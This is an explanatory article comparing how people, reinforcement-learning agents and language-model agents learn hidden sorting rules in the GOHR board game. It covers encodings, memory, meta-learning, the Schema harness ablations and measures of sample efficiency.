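REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, adjusts the policy directly. Its network scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities, and the agent samples its move from these probabilities. The random sampling lets the agent explore and makes it less likely to get stuck on a refused move, so Pulick and colleagues mask only the empty cells.

The algorithm waits until the board is clear. It then computes the return G for every move, which is the discounted reward from that move on, and subtracts the average return over the whole episode:

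$$\delta_t = G_t - \bar{G}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a_t \mid \phi(s_t); \theta)$$

In the short game, the three refused moves have returns of about −1 and the four accepted moves have returns of about 0, so the average return is −0.43. Each refused move therefore gets a δ of −0.57, which makes it less likely, and each accepted move gets a δ of +0.43, which makes it more likely.

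The refusal at move 3 gives the network very little information about where the red square should go. If all 12 available actions start equally likely, the update lowers the score of the refused action by 0.52 times the learning rate and raises each of the other 11 by 0.05 times the learning rate, even though eight of those 11 are also wrong. An accepted move is more useful because it raises the score of a correct action.

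When the agent clears a board without an error, every return and every δ is 0, so the weights do not change. Learning therefore stops once the policy clears boards without errors, even if the agent has not tried every move the rule permits.

REINFORCE learned far more slowly than DQN, so its runs lasted 60,000 boards. Pulick and colleagues suggest three reasons for the slower learning: REINFORCE draws its moves at random throughout, it adjusts its weights after each board rather than after each move, and it has no replay buffer.

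### Adding a critic

The average return over a board is a crude standard, because some moves are harder to get right than others. An actor-critic algorithm trains a second output, the critic, to predict the return from each state. Mathew and colleagues use a version called Advantage Actor-Critic, or A2C, in which the return minus the prediction, known as the advantage, determines how strongly to reinforce a move:

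$$A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$$

Early in training, a well-calibrated critic predicts −0.75, so a refusal has an advantage of −0.25 and an accepted move +0.75. If the critic later predicts −0.10 for a familiar kind of board, an accepted move there has an advantage of only +0.10 and a refusal −0.90. Unexpected results change the policy most, which is also true of many psychological models of learning.

The policy minimises a loss that combines the advantage with a bonus for variety:

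$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big(\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,A_t + \beta H_t\big)$$

H is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the available actions, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus keeps the policy from settling on a few actions too soon. Mathew and colleagues also have the agent make some moves entirely at random, with a probability that shrinks as it does in DQN. The agent adjusts its weights once per board and has no replay buffer, so it uses each refusal once.

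These algorithms begin with no expectation about stars or clockwise turns, but their settings can reflect earlier runs. Pulick and colleagues started each run with random weights, but they had already tuned the learning rates, network sizes and other settings so that both of their algorithms performed well across the rules in the experiment.

### How much of the past the agent sees

An agent learning a non-stationary rule needs some information about earlier moves. Pulick and colleagues gave their agents the current board plus the last two, four, six or eight accepted moves and the boards on which they were made. Combining these four lengths with five ways of writing the history gave 20 encodings, which ranged from 336 to 3,936 inputs. They tested each encoding on every rule with both algorithms, using 20 runs.

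More memory generally helped on non-stationary rules. For example, in one variant of Clockwise, the first accepted piece must go in bucket 0 and the second in bucket 1, the next two may go anywhere, and then the pattern repeats. If the two free pieces also go into buckets 0 and 1, an agent that sees only its last two moves cannot tell whether those pieces were fixed or free. The next piece may go anywhere after the fixed pieces but must go in bucket 0 after the free ones, so the agent can receive contradictory feedback. Performance on this rule improved greatly when memory increased from two moves to four, and only a little beyond that.

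The same extra memory made learning worse on rules about shape or colour. Past moves don't affect where a star may go, but the network has to learn that from feedback. In the encoding with six past moves, 144 of the 432 inputs describe history, and any of them may correlate by chance with a run of accepted moves. The extra memory did not affect learning on rules about quadrants of the board, for a reason given in the next part.

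The way past moves were encoded also affected learning. A move can be encoded by switching on one of 144 inputs, each standing for one action, or as three short lists for its row, column and bucket. In the first form, 36 different inputs represent a move into bucket 2, and the network has to learn what they have in common. The short lists give the bucket directly, which helped on the clockwise and alternating rules. The 144-input form sometimes did better on shape and colour rules. Supplying both forms did not reliably match the better of the two.

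A designer who does not know what kind of rule the agent will face therefore has to guess which design will suit it. Pulick and colleagues chose six past moves and the short lists as a compromise for their main experiments, and Mathew and colleagues used six past boards. When Mathew and colleagues left out the past boards, an agent with one of their two encodings could no longer learn a clockwise rule that lets the first piece go anywhere. In principle, the agent could have learned the rule by counting, since the number of pieces left on a nine-piece board shows how many moves it has made, but it did not.

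### Maps of cells and lists of pieces

The network also takes the current board as a list of numbers, and the choice of encoding determines which rules are simple for it to learn. Mathew and colleagues compared two encodings in 2025, and their 2026 report continues the comparison.

The feature-centric encoding resembles the one Pulick and colleagues used. It uses eight maps of the board, one for each shape and colour, and marks a cell with 1 if a piece there has that feature. A red square in cell 32 puts a 1 in that cell on both the "red" map and the "square" map. The eight maps give the network 288 inputs. The shared cell is the only information in the input that links the redness and the squareness to the same piece.

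The object-centric encoding gives each piece its own list of 20 numbers, followed by four more for the bucket it went into. Move 6 of the short game, in which the red square in the second column of the top row went into bucket 2, looks like this:

```
colour  shape   column   row      bucket
1000    0100    010000   000001   0010
```

| | Feature-centric | Object-centric |
|---|---|---|
| What the input lists | Eight maps of 36 cells | Up to nine pieces with 24 numbers each |
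| Where "star" appears | In 36 different inputs, one per cell | In the same place in every piece's list |
| What an action refers to | A cell and a bucket (144 actions) | A piece and a bucket (36 actions) |
| What the encoding gives directly | The exact cell | Colour, shape, column and row |

One quadrant rule sends every piece to the bucket nearest its quadrant of the board. With cell-based actions, a network could follow this rule without information about the pieces. It would need only a fixed preference for one bucket in each of the 36 cells, and the mask would remove the empty cells. The network could also follow the rule without memory, which explains why neither the amount of memory nor its form affected results on the quadrant rules.

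Shape Match is much harder in this form. The action "cell 32 to bucket 0" should score high when cell 32 holds a star and low when it holds a square. "Cell 8 to bucket 0" should be scored the same way based on what cell 8 holds, but it depends on different inputs and has a different output. Nothing in the encoding links the star input for cell 8 to the star input for cell 32.

The object-centric encoding provides that connection from the start. Mathew and colleagues feed it to a transformer, a type of network that processes each item in a set using information from the others. The transformer applies the same weights to every piece's list, so what it learns about a star in one place can help with a star elsewhere. The sharing is incomplete because the network's last layer has separate outputs for each piece's slot in the list. The encoding is also less suited to position rules, because the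 network must combine column and row to work out the quadrant.

Both encodings describe the same board, and either can be converted into the other, but they differ in which similarities are built in and which the agent has to learn. When people see two stars in different corners, they do not have to learn that both are stars. The designer's choice of encoding therefore gives the agent something like a prior before training begins.

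### What it costs to share nothing between cells

The counting in the previous section gives a rough estimate of this. A learner that remembers refusals makes 1.5 errors on average for each thing whose bucket it must find, or 6 for four shapes that may share buckets.

A learner that eliminates just as perfectly but carries nothing over from one cell to another has to learn a position rule by finding the bucket for each of the 36 cells, so it makes 36 × 1.5 = 54 errors. For a shape rule, it has to find the bucket for each of the 4 shapes in each cell. There are 36 × 4 = 144 such combinations, so it makes 144 × 1.5 = 216 errors.

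| Rule and learner | Buckets to find | Expected errors, remembering refusals | Expected errors, forgetting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule, shared across cells | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Quadrant rule, shared within each quadrant | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Position rule, nothing shared between cells | 36 | 54 | 108 |
| Shape rule, nothing shared between cells | 144 | 216 | 432 |

The learner would also have to wait for the combinations to appear. On random nine-piece boards, every cell has held a piece after about 15 boards, and every shape has appeared in every cell after about 86. A learner that also distinguished colours would face 576 combinations and make 864 errors.

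These figures are idealised, and real agents can do better or worse. After one refusal, a network only slightly lowers the value it assigns to a bucket, so it may need many refusals to rule out what elimination would rule out after one. However, its hidden layers share weights between cells, so what it learns about one cell, right or wrong, can spread to others. The calculation isolates the effect of treating each cell as a separate problem, which can make the same rule 36 times as hard to learn. The experiments are consistent with the direction of this effect, since agents with cell maps learned quadrant rules much more easily than shape rules, and the object-centric encoding removed most of that gap.

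### Training a network to learn rules

A person starts the game already knowing that shapes might matter. Meta-training aims to give a network the same advantage by training it on many rules before the one it is tested on.

In 2016, Yan Duan and colleagues described a method called RL², in which a slow reinforcement-learning process trains a network to carry out a fast one. The training program draws a task at random and has the network play several episodes of it in a row. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its previous action and the reward for that action. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a set of internal numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. The program keeps the hidden state between episodes and resets it only when a new task begins.

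The outer process adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all N episodes of a task, averaged over tasks:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} r_{n,t}\right]$$

Because the sum covers every episode, an early error can be worthwhile if it prevents several later ones. Training therefore favours moves that reveal the task. None of the algorithms described so far favours such moves while learning a single rule. Once the weights are fixed, a refused move on a new task changes only the hidden state, which in turn changes the next move.

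Such a network, trained on the 24 rules that give each of four shapes its own bucket, could learn to make about three errors on a new rule from that family, like the ideal learner of the previous section. It would not need to learn each cell separately, because cells never mattered in its training. Given a clockwise rule, however, the same network might keep trying assignments of shapes to buckets, even though none fits the rule. An agent trained from random weights on the clockwise rule might overtake it.

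DeepMind applied the idea on a far larger scale in 2023 with AdA (adaptive agent). AdA used a transformer with a long memory and trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with an enormous number of possible tasks. In some tasks, two objects that touched turned into another object, under hidden rules that the agent had to discover by trial and error. The training program kept selecting tasks near the limit of what the agent could do. AdA improved on new tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players did.

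### Language-model agents and the record of the game

Language models gained the same ability from more general training, on text about puzzles, science, games and computer programs. A model given the record of a GOHR board can propose in words that shape decides the bucket and choose a move to test that idea. This makes it more like one of Wason's students, who wrote down a reason for each set of numbers, than like DQN.

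Its weakness is keeping track of earlier moves, because the record grows with every move and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the record reaches that limit, the harness condenses older material into a summary, which can lose details. The agents of 2026 address this in several ways. Many of them play ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a contest whose winning entry used a small open-source model that wrote and ran Python code as it played. Karten's *Continual Harness* presents an agent that saves memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions during a game.

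Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, go further and have the language model write its whole understanding of a game as a program. The harness, also called Schema, stores the program and every move so far. The program P has to predict what each action will do:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1},\, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)$$

Here o is what the agent observes, a is its action and ô is the predicted next observation. The state z holds anything from the past that the program needs. For Clockwise, z could be the last bucket used, and for Shape Match it could be empty. The designers of the weight-updating agents had to fix the amount of memory in advance, which had drawbacks for both kinds of rule, whereas here the model can change it by editing a few lines of the program.

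The agent works through four operations, in whatever order it chooses:

1. It writes or revises the program to express its current hypothesis.
2. It replays all recorded moves through the program, and the harness lists every move where prediction and outcome differ.
3. It searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, which costs no moves in the real game. The goal can also be a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
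4. It submits the sequence, and the harness carries out one action at a time, comparing each outcome with the prediction. At the first mismatch, the harness cancels the rest and returns control to the model.

Zeng and colleagues did not test Schema on the GOHR, but the refused red square shows how the method would work there. After move 2, the program might contain the first line below. It predicts that move 3 will succeed, so the refusal produces a mismatch, and the model could replace the line with the second one:

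```
accepted = (piece.colour == "red" and bucket == 0)
accepted = (piece.shape == "star" and bucket == 0)
```

The new line reproduces all three moves so far. It also applies to every star in every cell, because the program refers to shape, not cell. This single edit makes a change that DQN would spread over hundreds of small adjustments. The line is still incomplete, and the next mismatch will come at move 6, when the bottom-right bucket accepts the square.

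### A hidden rule in twelve questions

Zeng and colleagues trace a case from a game in DiG-bench, a set of text-based games with hidden rules. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had to find out which strings of the letters a, b, c and d a rule accepts. It could ask about any string without penalty before taking a quiz in which it would lose lives for mistakes.

| Hypothesis in the program | Strings tried next | What happened |
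|---|---|---|
| None yet | a (yes) | The agent guessed that the last letter must be a |
| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba (all no) | The refusal of ba contradicted the guess |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac (all yes) | The acceptance of ac contradicted the guess |
| More a's than b's | baa (yes), abba (no), cad (yes) | All three agreed |

In Klayman and Ha's terms, the string ba was a positive test and ac, which ends in c, was a negative one. Wason's unsuccessful students seldom tried negative tests, and here one exposed the mistake. The final program reproduced all 107 moves that the harness could check, including those from earlier levels, and the agent answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

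Even so, another rule, "at least one a, and at least twice as many a's as b's", fits the same twelve answers and would also have passed the quiz. A string such as aaabb would distinguish the two rules, but neither the twelve answers nor the quiz included one. As in the Bayesian account, the record gives no basis for choosing between hypotheses that fit it equally well. The choice depends on which one the language model rates as more plausible, and so on its training.

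### What each part of the method contributes

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested each version on the ten ARC-AGI-3 games that had taken people the most actions. Using Claude Opus 4.8, the full system scored 72.9% on a measure that compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. The score fell to 58.8% when written notes replaced the program, 62.3% without the replay check, 59.2% without planning, and 52.4% without the step-by-step comparison of predictions and outcomes.

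In one recorded game, the agent without the replay check revised its program to fix a problem on the third level. The program had correctly predicted all 16 recorded moves on the first level, but after the revision it predicted only one. People run the same risk when they change a hypothesis to fit the latest result and forget an earlier one. Schema can avoid this because the harness stores every result, which human working memory cannot do.

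In another game, the agent without step-by-step comparison assumed that it could refuel at the same station more than once. It submitted a plan of 43 actions. The first action showed that the station had vanished, but the agent continued with the other 42 until it ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction had failed within the same plan.

The version without planning failed mainly because it chose poor routes. On one level it began with a program that had correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves, but it worked out its route by hand and needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action, so an agent can score low because it has the rules wrong or because it knows the rules but takes a poor route. The GOHR counts only refused moves, and a player who knows which moves the rule accepts has almost nothing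 left to plan.

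## The same rules given to people and to two algorithms

Planning matters little in the GOHR, so differences in play mostly reflect differences in learning. Pulick and colleagues gave the same rules to people, DQN and REINFORCE to test whether changing a rule's logical structure affects its difficulty in the same way for all three.

The people played in December 2022. The 2023 preprint reports the results and includes a long appendix on procedure. For the 2024 journal version, Pulick and colleagues rewrote the abstract, which now opens with the design of systems that combine people and machines.

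### Base rules and looser variants

The first experiment used four base rules. Two are stationary: Shape Match and Quadrant Nearby, which sends each piece to the bucket nearest its quadrant of the board. The other two are sequences: Clockwise, starting at the top left, and Bottom-left then Top-right, which alternates between those two buckets. A random guess has a one-in-four chance of being correct under each rule, so lucky guesses cannot explain why some rules are harder than others.

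The second experiment varied how much a rule permits. Pulick and colleagues call one rule more general than another if every sufficient policy for the second also works for the first, but not the reverse. For example, Clockwise Alternating Free is more general than Clockwise because it allows every second piece to go into any bucket. A player who keeps going clockwise never makes an error under either rule. A player who puts every second piece wherever they like never makes an error under Clockwise Alternating Free, but would often be wrong under Clockwise.

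Pulick and colleagues wrote six such variants. One of them, Shape Match 2 Options, does not strictly meet the definition, because its pairs of buckets do not include all the buckets that Shape Match uses. They chose these pairs because some participants would play both rules, and a policy learned on the first would otherwise have worked unchanged on the second. They saw no reason why the choice of buckets should affect difficulty. Three more rules repeated the shape rules with colours, for a total of thirteen.

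### How the people and the algorithms played

Pulick and colleagues recruited only people in the United States and paid them $2.50 to $3.50, depending on performance, for about 20 minutes. The final sample had 321 people, with 24 to 26 on each of the thirteen rules. Everyone played three rules in succession, but the analysis uses only the first. After three boards, a player could continue with the same rule or move on.

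The screen showed no log of moves, but it put a check mark over each piece the player had cleared on the current board. This probably helped more with rules about shapes and quadrants than with rules about sequences, since the check marks did not show the order of the moves.

Pulick and colleagues excluded only five people, who had guessed at random on all three rules and typed answers unrelated to the game. People who made little effort but typed something plausible stayed in the data, which adds noise to the human results.

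The algorithms' boards always had nine pieces, while people's boards had nine for stationary rules and eight for sequence rules. With eight pieces, a four-step cycle is complete when the board ends, and the next board continues the pattern. With nine pieces, the Clockwise rule ends one board on the top-left bucket and starts the next board there again, so the algorithms faced a small irregularity in the sequence rules that people did not.

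### Two measures of difficulty

For people, Pulick and colleagues used a measure called m*, the number of the move that begins a player's first streak of ten or more correct moves. If that streak follows an error on move 33, m* is 34. Players who never have such a streak receive a placeholder value higher than any real one.

No board had ten pieces, so every streak had to continue from one board to the next. A player who stopped after three boards had to begin the streak by the 18th accepted move if the boards had nine pieces, or by the 15th if they had eight. The placeholder therefore covers both people who could not find the rule and people who left before they had time to show that they knew it.

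Because the algorithms played thousands of boards, Pulick and colleagues could check more directly whether each algorithm had a sufficient policy. They counted a run as converged if it had no more than three errors in the last 150 boards. For converged runs, they recorded the terminal cumulative error (TCE), which is the total number of errors in the whole run. Other runs received a placeholder. In one example, DQN had made 305 errors by the end of 4,000 boards.

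The two measures have different units. The value of m* counts both correct moves and errors, but only until the streak begins, while TCE counts only errors, including those after the streak begins. An m* of 34 and a TCE of 305 therefore do not show that a person learned nine times as fast. The comparison depends on how the rules rank for each learner. The later Rutgers project that Gallos presents instead examines when the learner masters the rule, for both people and machines.

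To compare two rules, Pulick and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test. In effect, it pairs every player of one rule with every player of the other and counts how often the first player took longer. Only the order of the values matters, so the placeholders can be any number larger than the other values. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the rules were equally hard.

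### The base rules

People found the four base rules about equally hard. Among the six pairs of rules, the only significant difference was that people found the alternating rule, Bottom-left then Top-right, harder than Quadrant Nearby (p = 0.049). This difference would not be significant after correcting for six comparisons.

For both algorithms, every pair differed with p below 0.001. DQN made far fewer errors than REINFORCE, but they ranked the rules in the same order:

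1. Quadrant Nearby (easiest)
2. Bottom-left then Top-right
3. Clockwise
4. Shape Match (hardest, by a clear margin)

Pulick and colleagues had expected the two-step sequence to be easier than the four-step one, but were surprised by how hard Shape Match was. They attributed this difficulty to their cell-based encoding. The colour version of Shape Match supports their explanation, because it has the same logical structure, is encoded in the same way, and was just as hard for both algorithms.

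To explain the human results, Pulick and colleagues suggest that all four rules are close to patterns people already know, such as the movement of a clock. They propose testing this with other four-step patterns. A repeating cycle that starts at the top left can visit the other three buckets in six different orders. The encoding lists the buckets as four unordered options, so all six orders should be equally hard for DQN. If familiarity explains the human results, people should learn the clockwise order faster than one that jumps back and forth across the board.

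### How much a null result with 25 people shows

Some rules may have been harder for people than others, even though the test found no significant differences between them. With 25 people per rule, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one rule takes longer in about 73% of pairs made up of one player from each rule, and it is more likely to miss smaller differences. For example, the result for Shape Match and Clockwise (p = 0.72) is compatible with either rule taking longer in more than 60% of pairs.

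The algorithms had 50 runs, compared with 25 people, which lowers their smallest detectable difference to about 66% of pairs. More importantly, runs of the same program differ only in their random weights, moves and boards, while people differ in attention, memory and what they expect from a puzzle. The same gap in average difficulty could therefore be detectable in the algorithms but not in people. Showing that rule structure matters less to people would require comparing the sizes of the differences directly, which is not possible with these two measures.

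People may find some of the rules harder than others. The three lowest p-values, 0.049, 0.055 and 0.102, all come from comparisons with Bottom-left then Top-right. The data are too limited to show that this rule is the hardest of the four for people. If it is, that would be a reversal of the kind Bier and colleagues proposed looking for, because the rule was easier for both algorithms than Clockwise and Shape Match.

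### More general rules

A rule that permits more should be easier to learn, since the learner has more ways to be right. Both algorithms did better on every more permissive variant than on its base rule. People did no better on any of these variants, and did worse on all three sequence variants.

| Variant | Change from the base rule | p-value for "harder than the base rule", people | Errors per nine-piece board when guessing | Chance of ten correct guesses in a row |
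|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape Match 1 Free | One shape may go anywhere | 0.496 | 20 | About 1 in 3,900 |
| Shape Match 2 Options | Each shape has two buckets | 0.620 | 9 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Quadrant Nearby 2 Free | Pieces in two quadrants may go anywhere | 0.322 | 13.5 | About 1 in 110 |
| Bottom then Top | Either bottom bucket, then either top bucket | 0.014 | 9 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Clockwise Alternating Free | Every second move is free | 0.001 | 15 | 1 in 1,024 |
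| Clockwise 2 Free | The last two moves of every four are free | Below 0.001 | 15 | 1 in 256 to 1 in 4,096 |

For comparison, guessing on a base rule produces 27 errors per nine-piece board, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. The same tests gave p = 0.999 for the algorithms in every case, strong evidence that the variants were easier for them.

The p-values also indicate roughly how large the human effects are. In roughly 68% of pairs, the person playing Bottom then Top took longer than the person playing its base rule. The figure is about 76% for Clockwise Alternating Free and higher for Clockwise 2 Free.

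This result is strange because a player who found the base rule would have played the variant perfectly. Pulick and colleagues suggest that the looser rules provide too little useful negative feedback. An algorithm needs only one policy that works, and a looser rule allows more of them. People also reason by elimination, which requires rejected moves, because a move that succeeds under many possible rules eliminates few of them.

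Suppose a player has put a star in the top left bucket and a square in the top right, and suspects that shape decides the bucket. Under Clockwise, the third piece must go in the bottom right, so if the player tests the idea by putting another star in the top left, the move fails, which is evidence against the idea. Under Clockwise 2 Free, the third and fourth moves are free, so another star in the top left and another square in the top right both succeed. The cycle restarts on the fifth move, so a star in the top left succeeds again, and the player has now had five successes in a row that fit the idea, even though the rule ignores shape.

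Wason's students were in the same position. The player is making positive tests, and on a free move a positive test cannot fail.

The variants remove many refusals. On an eight-piece board, a player who has learned nothing yet but never repeats a refused move meets an average of 12 refusals under either base sequence, but only 6 under each of the two looser clockwise rules and about 5 under Bottom then Top.

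### Where the explanation falls short

Looser stationary rules also remove refusals. Quadrant Nearby 2 Free removes half of them, the same share as the looser clockwise rules, but people were not measurably slower on it. So sequences must differ from stationary rules in some other way, unless the experiment missed an effect on the stationary ones.

Perhaps people can see where the free moves are under a stationary rule. If every piece in the upper left may go anywhere, the player can notice this and concentrate on the rest of the board. In a sequence, nothing on the screen marks a free turn, so the player has to remember the order of recent moves. With the small working memory that Bera and colleagues estimated, a four-step cycle with two free turns is hard to track.

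Another possible explanation is that people already have the idea of "clockwise" but not of "top left, then anything, then bottom right, then anything". Refusals under plain Clockwise push players towards the familiar pattern, but they can play the looser versions for a long time without seeing anything that suggests it. If so, the base rule would be unusually easy for people, but general rules would not necessarily be hard for them.

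Bottom then Top helps to separate the two explanations because it has no free moves and is arguably simpler to put into words than its base rule. If familiarity alone explained the differences in difficulty, it should have been at least as easy as the base rule. It was harder, which favours the explanation based on feedback, but its p-value is the largest of the three.

### Testing the human result

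The streak measure favours the general rules. Under Bottom then Top, each guess succeeds half the time, so the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Under Clockwise Alternating Free, any ten consecutive moves include five restricted ones, each with a 1 in 4 chance of success, so the chance is (1/4)⁵, also 1 in 1,024. Under Clockwise 2 Free, the chance depends on where the streak starts. A streak that begins with two free moves contains only four restricted ones, so its chance is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256.

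Because a streak can start at many points, someone who only guessed over three to seven boards would appear to have mastered Bottom then Top about 2% to 5% of the time, and a base rule less than 0.02% of the time. Refused moves also add to m*, and players have fewer moves refused under the general rules. Both biases make the general sequence rules look easier than they were, yet people still took longer on them. Correcting the measure would therefore probably strengthen the finding.

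The same biases weaken the null results for the stationary variants. A player who picks pieces at random from a fresh board has about a 1 in 110 chance of producing a streak under Quadrant Nearby 2 Free, and such lucky streaks could have hidden a real increase in difficulty. The contrast between sequences, where generality hurt people's performance, and stationary rules, where it seemed to make no difference, is therefore less secure than one would conclude from the p-values.

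TCE is biased too. On a nine-piece board, an agent that has learned nothing makes 27 errors under Clockwise but 15 under its looser versions. Even if an agent needed the same number of boards to learn either rule, its total would be lower on the looser one. Some of the algorithms' apparent preference for general rules therefore comes from counting errors. The number of boards before convergence would better show whether they also learned those rules faster.

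Running six tests also makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083. Both clockwise results remain significant at that threshold, but Bottom then Top (p = 0.014) does not. It also narrowly fails Holm's less strict method, which requires the third-smallest of six p-values to be below 0.0125.

The two Clockwise results are not independent, because both compare a variant with the same 24 people who played plain Clockwise. If those people happened to be unusually quick, both variants would look harder than they are. There is good evidence that loosening Clockwise in these two ways slows people down. The broader claim that people find more general sequences harder depends on a second base rule, for which the result was weaker, and confirming it would require other sequences and new participants.

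### A new encoding changes the algorithms' order

Pulick and colleagues attributed the difficulty of Shape Match to their encoding, but their tests of 20 encodings could not confirm this directly because all 20 used the same cell maps for the current board and differed only in how they presented past moves.

In 2025, Mathew and colleagues trained the same type of agent on 18 rules, once with the board given as maps of cells and once as lists of pieces. They measured moves by M*, the median m* over five runs. They also recorded the first board from which the error rate averaged no more than 0.25 over ten boards, again taking the median.

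| Rule | Moves, cell maps | Boards, cell maps | Moves, object lists | Boards, object lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrant Nearby | 273 | 14 | 667 | 33 |
| Each shape has a bucket | 9,413 | 403 | 683 | 20 |
| Each colour has a bucket | 9,527 | 426 | 565 | 17 |
| Clockwise, starting anywhere | 32,638 | 3,592 | 738 | 53 |
| Clear pieces in reading order, any bucket | 1,071 | 62 | 689 | 74 |
| Clear pieces in reading order, nearest bucket | 1,189 | 62 | 2,478 | 149 |
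| Clear one piece of each shape in turn, any bucket | 2,377 | 14,145 | 4,530 | 3,294 |

With cell maps, the agent took nearly seven times as many boards to learn the colour rule as to learn to clear pieces in reading order into the nearest bucket. With object lists, the reading-order rule took almost nine times as many boards as the colour rule. The rules, learning algorithm and rewards were the same, so the reversal comes from how the board and the agent's actions were represented.

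With the new object-list encoding, the number of moves fell by a factor of about 14 for the shape rule and by a factor of 44 for the clockwise rule. However, Quadrant Nearby took more than twice as many moves.

The change also removed most of the contrast between people and machines on simple rules. The moves needed for the quadrant, shape and clockwise rules ranged from 273 to 32,638 with cell maps but only from 667 to 738 with object lists, though the number of boards still varied from 20 to 53. These rules can therefore be about equally hard for an agent that knows nothing about clocks, as they seemed to be for people. Familiarity may still help people, but roughly equal difficulty is no longer evidence that it does.

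Some of the difficulty order was the same under both encodings. The hardest rules required the agent to clear one piece of each shape or colour in turn. They were especially hard when the agent also had to choose the right piece of that shape or colour by its place in reading order. Pulick and colleagues did not give people these rules, so their data cannot show whether people would find them hard too.

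Even with similar cell maps, the shape rule was harder than Clockwise for DQN and REINFORCE, while Clockwise was much harder for Mathew and colleagues' agent. Mathew and colleagues' version of Clockwise lets the first piece go in any bucket, so the agent can no longer tell the next bucket from the number of pieces left. They also represented each past move as one of 144 options, which had worked less well for sequences in Pulick and colleagues' tests. The learning algorithm and the network differed as well, so it is impossible to tell from these two studies which difference mattered.

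### What the two difficulty tables can support

Five runs per rule is few, but differences as large as 14-fold and 44-fold are unlikely to come from chance alone. The range of five runs contains the true median about 94% of the time. Mathew and colleagues reprinted the same figures in 2026, so that report is not a second test. They describe all of the work as exploratory because they made hundreds of comparisons, and they attach no confidence level to any of their conclusions.

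The rankings also depend on the measure. Across the 18 rules, the rankings by moves and by boards were strongly correlated, at 0.87 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). But for the rule that requires one piece of each shape in turn, the agent with cell maps first made ten correct moves in a row after 2,377 moves, or a few hundred boards at most, and did not keep its error rate low until board 14,145. Any bucket is correct under this rule, and once two pieces remain, a random choice of piece is right at least half the time, so ten correct moves in a row are weak evidence that the agent has learned the rule. When Mathew and colleagues required fifteen correct moves instead of ten in a separate analysis of the same rule, the figure rose from 2,377 to 124,342 moves.

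The people in the 2022 experiment played too few boards to show whether their streaks lasted. A player who reached ten correct moves on a general rule could have made errors on the next board without changing m*.

Because an agent's results depend on how the board is encoded, a reversed order of difficulty between people and one agent is not enough to show that a task suits people better than reinforcement learning. Shape Match looked like such a task in 2023, but two years later a different encoding made it one of the easiest rules for an agent. The effect of generality may be less sensitive to the encoding, since a looser rule gives any agent more policies that work and fewer refusals to count. The 18 rules did not include the looser variants, so that prediction is untested.

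## How many attempts each learner needs

With a new encoding, Mathew and colleagues' agent needed 20 boards instead of 403 to learn the rule that gives each shape its own bucket. The people in the 2022 experiment played at most seven boards for any one rule. Numbers like these describe sample efficiency, which is how few attempts a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. To compare two learners, a researcher has to fix that level and decide what counts as an attempt.

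### Moves, episodes, hours, computation and money

A learner can look quick or slow depending on whether its practice is measured in moves, episodes or hours. Moves are the finest unit, because each one brings its own feedback. Episodes are coarser, since two players may both master a rule on their third board even though one made 5 errors and the other made 50. Hours suit people, who think and tire in real time, but are less informative for a program that can play thousands of boards while a person plays one.

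An algorithm can also use more computation so that it needs fewer moves. Over 4,000 nine-piece boards with 305 errors, DQN makes 36,305 moves. After each one it trains on 256 stored moves, so it processes about 9.3 million in all. Doubling the 256 might reduce the number of new moves the agent needs, but it would also double the computation for each one. Schema also uses computation to reduce its moves when it searches for a plan inside its own program. People can think longer before they act too, but nobody can search thousands of sequences in their head.

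Which unit to use depends on which resource is scarce. If every wrong attempt ruins a chemical sample, the number of moves matters most. If the agent practises in a free simulator, a million wasted moves may matter less than an hour of a technician's time.

### Atari: from 38 days of play to two hours

For years, the standard evidence that machines learn slowly came from Atari games. In 2015, DeepMind trained DQN separately on each of 49 games, using 200 million frames per game, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The professional tester who supplied the human scores had practised each game for about two hours. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues recorded people's scores from their first moments with a game and found that people learned to play well in minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours.

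Researchers then set a limit of 100,000 actions per game. Agents hold each action for four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or about 1 hour and 51 minutes of play, close to the tester's practice time. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, an agent that learns a model of each game and uses it to search ahead. Across 26 games, its median score was 109% of the tester's, on a scale where random play scores 0. It used 1/500 as much data as DQN.

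Tsividis and colleagues tried a different approach in the same year with EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent. EMPA starts by assuming, as people do with a new game, that the screen shows objects, that objects come in kinds, and that rules determine what happens when two kinds touch. It assigns probabilities to possible rules, seeks out contacts whose results it cannot yet predict, and plans by simulating the game. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as quickly as people did, within minutes of play. Some of this efficiency came from what its designers already knew, because they gave it a list of objects instead of raw pixels, and it expressed its theories in much the same terms as the games' programmers. The object-centric encoding helped on Shape Match in the same way.

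By 2021, agents could learn Atari-style games in the same playing time as people if they had either a lot of computation or the right assumptions. Language-model agents need a different test, because their training text describes Atari's games at length. The 2026 comparisons use games invented for the purpose.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

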